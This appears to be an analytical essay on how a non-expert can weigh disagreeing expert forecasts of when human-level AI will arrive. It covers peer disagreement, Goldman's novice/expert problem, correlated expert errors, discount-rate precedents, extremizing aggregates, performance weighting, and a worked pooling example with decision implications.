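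Judging people's reliability by their views on related questions causes trouble. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and what role rights play in ethics, so even when Ann sets aside her view on abortion, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. Elga uses this case to explain why the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up all their controversial opinions.

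Researchers who disagree about AI timelines often disagree about related questions too. One who expects HLMI by 2030 and one who expects it in 2073 probably also disagree about what benchmark scores show and how much research AI can automate. Each could therefore deny that the other is an equally good judge and keep their own forecast. This makes the equal weight view, on which people should give an equal's opinion as much weight as their own, less demanding, but it also leaves the view with little effect on the people who disagree most. Readers with no settled opinion about benchmarks or automated research can't dismiss either researcher in this way.

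If the diners give both answers equal weight, they should divide their confidence evenly between $43 and $45, rather than conclude that each share of the bill is $44, which neither of them calculated. Similarly, if one credible researcher is nearly sure of 2030 and another is nearly sure of 2073, a reader should take both dates seriously instead of settling on 2051. If the researchers are very unsure, the dates in between become more plausible.

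### The novice's five sources of evidence

Elga explains what to do once you have decided how far to trust an adviser, but not how to decide, a question he calls "huge, difficult, and domain-specific". That question is the main one for a reader of AI surveys, and Alvin Goldman takes it up in *Experts* (2001). Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to judge between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that a novice can try to assess either the issue or the experts, and calls assessing the issue "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to assess the experts.

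**Arguments.** Novices can rarely tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Anyone can look up how fast AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown, but it is much harder to judge whether that growth will carry over to ordinary jobs, which is what people who forecast early and late dates disagree about. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other cannot reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman also warns that quick, fluent answers may only show that someone is a practised debater. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate on AI risk did not produce a clear winner of this kind.

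A non-expert can ask how many other experts agree with each view. The answer is easy to find in a survey but hard to interpret, for reasons explained below.

**Other experts' appraisals** include degrees, prizes and publications. Every ESPAI respondent has published at a leading AI venue, so publication doesn't help a reader choose between those who give early dates and those who give late ones. It is also evidence of skill in research rather than in forecasting. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasting, but mostly on questions with much shorter horizons. In 2022 they gave later dates than the experts for advanced AI, but in 2026 they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so trusting one group's credential over the other's doesn't consistently favor earlier or later dates.

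**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies similarly gain from predictions of rapid progress. Suppose a company's leader has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within five years if the prediction is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. A reader who thought AGI within five years was 50% likely should move only to 53% on hearing the prediction. If a disinterested academic's chances of making the same prediction were 60% and 20%, the reader should move to 75%. A financial interest is therefore a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is true.

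Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect. To attract funding, for example, researchers might exaggerate what their field can achieve. LEAP found few differences between industry staff and other experts. This is some evidence against a strong bias peculiar to companies, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the groups share.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore identify a good astronomer by checking past predictions, without learning astronomy. Anyone will also be able to see whether HLMI has arrived, but by then the forecasts will be of no use. Until then, readers have only the results of short-range forecasts, which don't show who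 is right about the date.

### Why counting heads is weak evidence

It is natural to think that each additional expert who agrees with a claim makes it more likely. Goldman shows when this is wrong. Let $H$ be the claim that HLMI will arrive by 2047, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two researchers who believe it. To update on both opinions, a reader multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ \text{not } H)}$$

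The left-hand fraction is what $X$'s opinion is worth by itself, and the right-hand one is what $Y$ adds. If $Y$ believes whatever $X$ believes, the top and bottom of the right-hand fraction are both 1, and $Y$ adds nothing. $Y$ also adds nothing by adopting $X$'s opinion only 80% of the time, whether or not the opinion is true, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1.

For $Y$ to add evidence, $Y$ must be more likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong. Suppose each researcher has a 60% chance of believing $H$ if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Here is how far a reader who starts at 50% should move:

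| Who believes $H$ | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten, nine of whom copy the first | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten, with each after the first adding a factor of 1.1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Ten who are fully independent, given the truth about $H$ | 58 | 98% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming independence. If 100 fully independent researchers split 55 to 45 in favour of $H$, the opposing opinions cancel out and leave a majority of ten, so the reader should again be 98% sure. In practice, a nearly even split doesn't justify that much confidence, because real researchers are not independent.

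Researchers may agree because they learned from the same people. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. The gap in HLMI dates between researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied elsewhere might have a similar cause, though nobody has shown this. Even if two researchers never influenced each other, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence if they would always respond to the same evidence in the same way.

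Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree can count as evidence even if they are only partly independent of one another. A researcher who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument and finds none adds some support for it, because they might have found one. Goldman thinks novices can often assume that scientists check one another in this way.

That assumption is doubtful for AI timelines, since few ESPAI respondents have thought much about them. The respondents' dates are too far apart for them to be simply copying one another, so their views probably depend on one another mainly through shared papers, benchmarks and training. Their forecasts are therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than a sample of 1,714 people suggests. Goldman adds that when opinion is divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent.

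### Whether AI researchers are experts on dates

Goldman's five sources help a novice choose between experts, but there may be no experts on when human-level AI will arrive. An expert in his strong sense must know a substantial number of truths about a subject and be able to use them to answer new questions. Knowing a little more than everyone else isn't enough. In a weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it.

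AI researchers are experts in the strong sense on how AI systems work, but many have barely looked into when HLMI will arrive, so they don't clearly qualify as experts on that question even in the weak sense. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* notes more generally that people can be experts in several areas and still be systematically wrong in another.

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack practice in forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. But they argue that familiarity with the technology and its history puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses. They consider the forecasts one important piece of evidence to combine with others, such as trends and economic models, and not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

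AI Impacts goes further, saying in its FAQ that the answers vary so much that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. One of its two reasons for surveying them anyway is that the surveys disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe. This is a strong defence because it depends only on what researchers think, not on whether they are right.

The other reason is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate AI or speed it up is already relying on a guess about the future, and AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This defence does depend on accuracy, but researchers only have to guess better than the people who would otherwise be guessing.

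Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that experts meet even this standard. He argues that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. Early results from LEAP give the experts a little support. Their forecasts of AI's mathematical and software abilities were below what now seems likely, but the public's were even lower. This modest advantage comes from experts who spent far longer on their answers than ESPAI respondents did.

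### Four common inferences

Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. Christensen observes that disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at assessing it, so the spread of forecasts is a reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain. But people who disagree about the date can still rule out some views, so the disagreement doesn't justify what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. In ESPAI, at least 85% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years. A reader who is sure that it won't arrive this century disagrees with most of the field, including many researchers who expect it late.

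Disagreement among experts casts as much doubt on late forecasts for HLMI as on early ones, so it doesn't imply that HLMI is far off, as some people infer. A wide spread of forecasts can even raise the probability of an early arrival. If every researcher in 2023 had been sure that HLMI would come within ten years of 2047, its chance of arriving by 2027 would have been almost zero. In the actual averaged forecast, the 50% date was also 2047, but the chance of arrival by 2027 was 10%, because some researchers expected HLMI soon and many were unsure.

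The inference has some truth, since experts often come to agree when only a few well-understood steps remain. Their disagreement is therefore evidence that HLMI isn't imminent, but only weak evidence, because experts don't always agree that an advance is near before it happens. For example, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem years before most LEAP experts expected it to.

Disagreement among experts doesn't make a non-expert's opinion as good as theirs. To keep a confident opinion against many of the researchers, a reader would need some reason to trust their own judgement over the researchers', other than the belief that the researchers are wrong about HLMI. Choosing the expert who already agrees with you has the same fault as the diner's 70%, because it uses the disputed opinion to decide who is reliable. Kelly's view doesn't help much either, because it favours people who have assessed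 the evidence well, and a novice has little reason to think they have.

Still, the disagreement leaves a lot of room for moderate opinions. Kelly thinks two people with the same evidence can reasonably hold slightly different probabilities, so a reader who gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2043 doesn't have to change that estimate because someone else says 35%. Readers may also know things that AI researchers don't. A nurse knows better than most programmers what nursing involves, which matters for a forecast of when machines could do every job. That knowledge is evidence about how hard the job is, but not about how fast AI will improve.

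The most sensible of the four inferences is that a reader should take the median forecast. A novice who cannot tell which researchers are more reliable has little reason to stray far from the median, and it is a safer choice than a favourite expert's forecast. But the median depends heavily on the wording and format of the question. It also gives every respondent the same weight, including those who had hardly thought about the subject.

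Even a well-chosen median is a single year, and many respondents gave dates far from it. A reader can reasonably centre a forecast on the median, but should also give some probability to earlier and later dates.

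## How to turn a spread of forecasts into one's own probabilities

The probability a reader should give to very early and very late dates depends on why the experts disagree. If they are all estimating the same thing and their errors are unrelated, averaging cancels most of the errors, and the reader can be far more certain than any single expert. If they hold rival theories about AI, only one of which is right, averaging doesn't reveal which one. The reader should then divide belief among the theories and will end up about as uncertain as the linear pool, which is the plain average of everyone's probabilities.

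### The same answers, two conclusions

In the fixed-probabilities format of the 2023 ESPAI, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the logarithms of the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.95. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1,714 people who answered on HLMI had used this format, and that each answer was an unbiased measurement of the true wait with its own independent error. The standard error of the average logarithm would be $0.95/\sqrt{1714} \approx 0.023$, and the 95% range for the true wait would be

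$$20 \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.023} \approx 19.1 \text{ to } 20.9 \text{ years}$$

A reader who believed this would be nearly sure that HLMI will arrive between late 2042 and late 2044.

Now suppose that each answer follows from a different theory of AI progress, that one of the theories is exactly right, and that the reader has no idea which. The true wait is then like a random draw from the answers:

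$$20 \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.95} \approx 3 \text{ to } 130 \text{ years}$$

The linear pool is wider still, because it also includes each expert's own uncertainty.

The two-year range is too narrow to be believable. Even someone who knew everything all the experts know could not name the year, because the date also depends on wars, laws and discoveries that nobody can foresee. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls this "irreducible uncertainty" and gives the example of which party will control the US Senate after the next election. But the range of 3 to 130 years may be too wide, because it assumes that the researchers' mistakes don't cancel at all.

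### A precedent from economics

Economists faced the same choice when they surveyed one another about discount rates. A discount rate determines how much less a cost or benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. The rate matters a great deal for climate policy, because £1 received in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%.

*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) used the opinions of 2,160 economists on the right discount rate for projects to limit climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Weitzman treated this spread as uncertainty about the rate and gave every answer equal weight, but he averaged the present values the rates imply rather than the rates themselves.

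Suppose one economist would discount the future at 1% a year and another at 7%. At 1%, £1 in 100 years is worth 37p today, and at 7% it is worth about 0.1p. The average is about 18.5p, which is equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%, although the average of the two rates is 4%. Over 400 years the equivalent rate falls to 1.2%. The lower rate determines almost the whole result because, at 7%, money in the distant future is worth almost nothing today.

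Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, showed that this method is appropriate only for some kinds of disagreement. Weitzman had asked economists what "real interest rate" they thought "should" be used. Some may have answered with an ethical view about how much future generations matter, and others with a forecast of market interest rates. If the answers are ethical views, asking more economists only measures the disagreement more precisely. If they are forecasts, each one carries some information about a rate that people will eventually observe, so more answers should reduce the uncertainty.

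Weitzman had not asked the economists for their reasons, so Freeman and Groom could not measure how much the economists' errors overlapped and tried several assumptions instead. Even when they counted the whole survey as equivalent to only 12 independent forecasters, the 400-year rate was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The estimated cost of emitting a ton of carbon was $5.35 if the answers were forecasts and $15.93 under Weitzman's method, so the estimate varied by a factor of three depending on why the economists disagreed.

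It can also help to ask experts which answers they would accept, as well as which they prefer. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) found that experts disagreed about the best discount rate and how to derive it, but more than three quarters considered 2% acceptable. A survey of AI researchers could ask which arrival dates they would consider reasonable for someone else to forecast.

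On Freeman and Groom's reasoning, surveying more researchers should reduce the uncertainty about AI timelines, because timelines are forecasts. But researchers also disagree because they hold different views about benchmarks, automated research and the limits of current methods. If 60% of them trust benchmark trends and 40% don't, surveying thousands more would measure that split accurately without showing which side is right. The disagreement therefore reflects both independent errors and rival theories, and a larger survey would average out only the errors.

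### How many independent experts a survey is worth

The correlation between experts' errors, written $\rho$, describes this middle ground. It is 0 if one expert's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose $n$ experts each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of their errors is $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ plus $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

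$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2 \times \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The average of $N$ independent experts would have variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

$$N = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,714 respondents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. Ten respondents would be equivalent to 2.7, so the other 1,704 add very little. The equivalent number of independent experts, $N$, can never exceed $1/\rho$, however large the survey.

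Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied more general cases of this problem and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, called the result surprising and said that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little" information.

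Nobody can measure the correlation from a single question such as the date of HLMI, but researchers have measured it for experts who answered many questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, checked whether experts' central estimates fell above or below the truth. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts in a study for US and European nuclear safety authorities, and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents. But Kallen and Cooke could not rule out that the experts were independent in about half of the 28 panels they examined. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used a different measure on 40 panels and found a mean correlation of 0.39. A value of 0.3 is therefore plausible for AI researchers, but the evidence for it comes from other fields.

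The correlation matters in another way too, because shared errors are invisible in the spread of answers. We can split each expert's error into a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a personal part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Answers to the same question differ only because of the personal part. The variance of 0.90 among the logarithms of the HLMI answers is therefore an estimate of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the variance of the error that everyone shares is

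$$\rho\sigma^2 = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 0.90$$

With this many respondents, the personal errors almost disappear from the average and the shared error remains. Here is what different correlations imply:

| Correlation | 10 experts are worth | 1,714 experts are worth | 95% range for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,714 | 19 to 21 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 11 to 37 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6 to 68 years |
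| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3 to 130 years |

If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.5, the range is as wide as the spread of their answers, as it would be if they held rival theories and only one was right. Above 0.5, the range is wider than that spread. So a reader who suspects that AI researchers share a large bias should be less certain than the survey's spread suggests.

### Whether an average is too cautious

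There is also a mathematical case for being more certain than the linear pool. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated and is too cautious. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that an average of two calibrated forecasts is also uncalibrated when each is a whole probability distribution, as forecasts of dates are.

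Suppose an event is 50% likely beforehand, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. If both clues point to "yes", both forecasters say 80%, so their average is 80%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the two odds of 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and say 94%, which is how often the event happens when both clues point to "yes".

Baron and colleagues correct for this by pushing the average probability $p$ towards 0 or 1:

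$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

The formula raises the odds to the power $a$. If $a$ is 1, the probability stays the same. If $a$ is 2.5, an illustrative value, 60% becomes 73% and 90% becomes 99.6%. In forecasts of international events, values above 1 made averaged forecasts more accurate.

They give two reasons why the average of a group's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. The first is that someone who should say 99% can be too high by only one point but too low by many, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. The second applies to both the mean and the median. Sensible forecasters give probabilities closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more of it. If everyone says 60% on the basis of different evidence, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. *Combining multiple probability predictions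 using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses data from more than 1,300 experts to develop a related method that also has a single adjustable number.

This correction would drastically change AI timelines. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Setting $a$ to 2.5 changes these to 3% and 97%.

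That would be justified only if the experts had largely separate evidence and judged it well. If the two forecasters in the example had seen the same clue, the right answer would still be 80%. If each had a separate clue that was right 60% of the time but believed it was right 80% of the time, the correct probability when both said "yes" would be 69%. The average of 80% would already be too high, and raising it would make it worse. Baron and colleagues have found cases where the best value of $a$ was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were much too extreme.

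AI researchers share much of their evidence, and some must be overconfident, since many were nearly certain of dates that can't all be right. Averaging their forecasts gives a less certain one, which may roughly offset their overconfidence, but too few forecasts of human-level AI have been settled to check this.

The formula also assumes that a person with no evidence would say 50%. That makes sense for a contest between two candidates, but not for the arrival of HLMI by 2030. Suppose an uninformed person would say 5%, and two experts with separate evidence each raise that to 10%. Combining their evidence gives about 19%, but the formula with $a$ at 2.5 would move their average in the wrong direction, to 0.4%.

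### Giving more weight to better forecasters

One could rely more on the experts who forecast best instead of correcting the average. Roger Cooke's method for doing this is well established in risk analysis. In a typical panel, 11 experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for about 14 test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

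The analyst then scores each expert's calibration by checking how often the true values fell into each part of the expert's range. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. An expert whose ranges miss the true value eight times is clearly overconfident. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores so that an expert can't do well by giving uselessly wide ranges.

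In Cooke's results from 49 panels, the central estimates from performance-weighted forecasts were off by an average of 2.2 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times when every expert had equal weight. A few huge errors can dominate such averages, but the difference supports his advice to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". He also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed.

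This method is hard to use for AI timelines because suitable test questions are hard to find. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are easy to check, but in the AI Digest's 2025 survey they hardly distinguished people who expected HLMI early from those who expected it later. Weights based on such forecasts would reflect skill at forecasting benchmarks, which might have little to do with skill at forecasting HLMI. Test questions about AI also tend to depend on the same few advances, so 14 of them may provide much less information than 14 questions about unrelated events.

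Short-range questions are more useful for measuring overconfidence. For example, the same participants were overconfident about AI companies' revenue. A reader who knows this should widen the participants' forecasts for harder questions, and can do so without deciding whose central date is best.

### A worked example

Neither the correlation nor the best forecasters can be identified with confidence, so a practical approach is to choose a few distinct views, weight each by how much one trusts it, and average them. 80,000 Hours finds no group of forecasters especially reliable and thinks each has different weaknesses, which is a reason to include several. The example below uses three views of when AI will match expert humans at nearly all non-physical work.

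The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, represents the early view. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. Three more years raise the probability and the possibility of a slowdown lowers it, so 75% by the end of 2030 is a reasonable reading. The later figures in the table are assumptions that continue the same view.

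The middle view comes from LEAP's experts. Their spring 2026 answers to the Forecasting Research Institute imply about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, rising to 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The institute published no figure for 2030. Estimating one with a straight line from zero in spring 2026 gives about 7%, and a smooth curve gives about 4%, so the example uses 5%.

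Sceptics are harder to represent, because few of them have published probabilities. The best substitute is the median answers on FAOL in the 2023 ESPAI. One format gave 2% by 2043 and 10% by 2073, and the other gave 10% by 2063 and 50% by 2093. These answers are three years old and also cover physical work, so they probably make the sceptics' view of AGI look later than it is. A compromise between the two formats gives the last row:

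| View | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (AI Futures Project) | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| Middle (LEAP experts) | 5% | 22% | 80% |
| Late (FAOL answers) | 1% | 2% | 40% |

Suppose a reader gives half the weight to the middle view and a quarter to each of the others. The chance by 2030 is then

$$0.25 \times 75\% + 0.5 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 1\% = 21.5\%$$

These are the results for this and three other sets of weights, with straight lines between the known points to find the year in which the forecast reaches 50%:

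| Weights (early, middle, late) | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 21.5% | 35% | 75% | 2055 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 40% | 57% | 86% | 2036 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 11% | 23% | 70% | 2064 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 10% | 19% | 62% | 2078 |

The probability of human-level AI by 2030 depends almost entirely on how much weight the reader gives the early view. Moving ten points of weight from the middle view to the early one raises that probability by 7 points, while moving ten points from the middle view to the late one lowers it by less than half a point. For 2100, the choice between the middle and late views matters more: the first change moves the probability by 2 points and the second by 4. The early view dominates the near term because the other views contribute almost nothing to the probability by 2030. The economist with the low rate dominated the distant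 future in Weitzman's method for the same reason.

Readers should therefore put the most effort into deciding how far to trust the early view. Lifland and colleagues follow the evidence closely, and many forecasts of AI progress have turned out too cautious, which is a reason to trust them. But they are a handful of people who work together, and their latest change rests largely on one estimate by METR, a nonprofit, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is close to 1.3, much of the reason for the change disappears.

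The group's earlier reasoning also shows how easily related evidence can seem independent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, Daniel Kokotajlo becomes slightly more confident because three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding gave nearly the same answer. The methods used different measures: the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three together provide only as much information as 1.5 independent methods.

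Another member of the group, Brendan Halstead, made the opposite adjustment. The model gave him a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered these figures too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model might have missed. A reader who thinks the early view's 75% for 2030 is too confident can do the same. Lowering it to 50% and keeping the original weights reduces the pooled forecast from 21.5% to about 15%.

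The LEAP figure may instead need adjusting upward. The experts gave their forecasts in April and May, before AI solved two famous problems in mathematics. If those results would have led them to raise their probability for 2030 from 5% to 10%, the pooled forecast would rise by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Why the early chance can matter more than the median

Many decisions depend on the probability that AGI arrives before some deadline, and the median year says little about that. Imagine a government that could spend $2 billion now on preparing for AGI. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the preparations will prevent $40 billion of harm. If it arrives later, there will be time to prepare anyway, and the early spending will have been wasted. The government should spend the money if

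$$p \times 40 > 2, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 5\%$$

where $p$ is the chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

With the reader's original weights, $p$ is 21.5%, and the expected benefit is $8.6 billion, more than four times the cost. An official who looked only at the median year, 2055, would probably see no need to hurry.

Forecasts with very different medians can support the same decision. The last two sets of weights in the table give medians of 2064 and 2078, but their chances for 2030 are 11% and 10%, so the expected benefits are $4.3 billion and $4 billion. Someone who relied on the LEAP experts alone would be exactly at the break-even point of 5%, so a small error in the guess for 2030 would change the decision.

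Pushing the average towards 0 or 1 with $a$ at 2.5 would lower the 21.5% chance to 3.8%, and the government should then keep its money. But the three groups disagree mostly about how to interpret evidence they share, so there is little reason for such a correction. A reader who applied it would almost dismiss the early view without having found anything wrong with it.

Other decisions depend on AGI arriving late. Someone considering a long professional training might find it worthwhile only if AI can't do the job before 2040. The original weights give a 65% chance of that, and the weights that favour the early view give 43%. A person who wants at least an even chance that the training will be worthwhile would therefore take it under the original weights but not under the others. How long after 2040 AGI arrives hardly matters to this decision.
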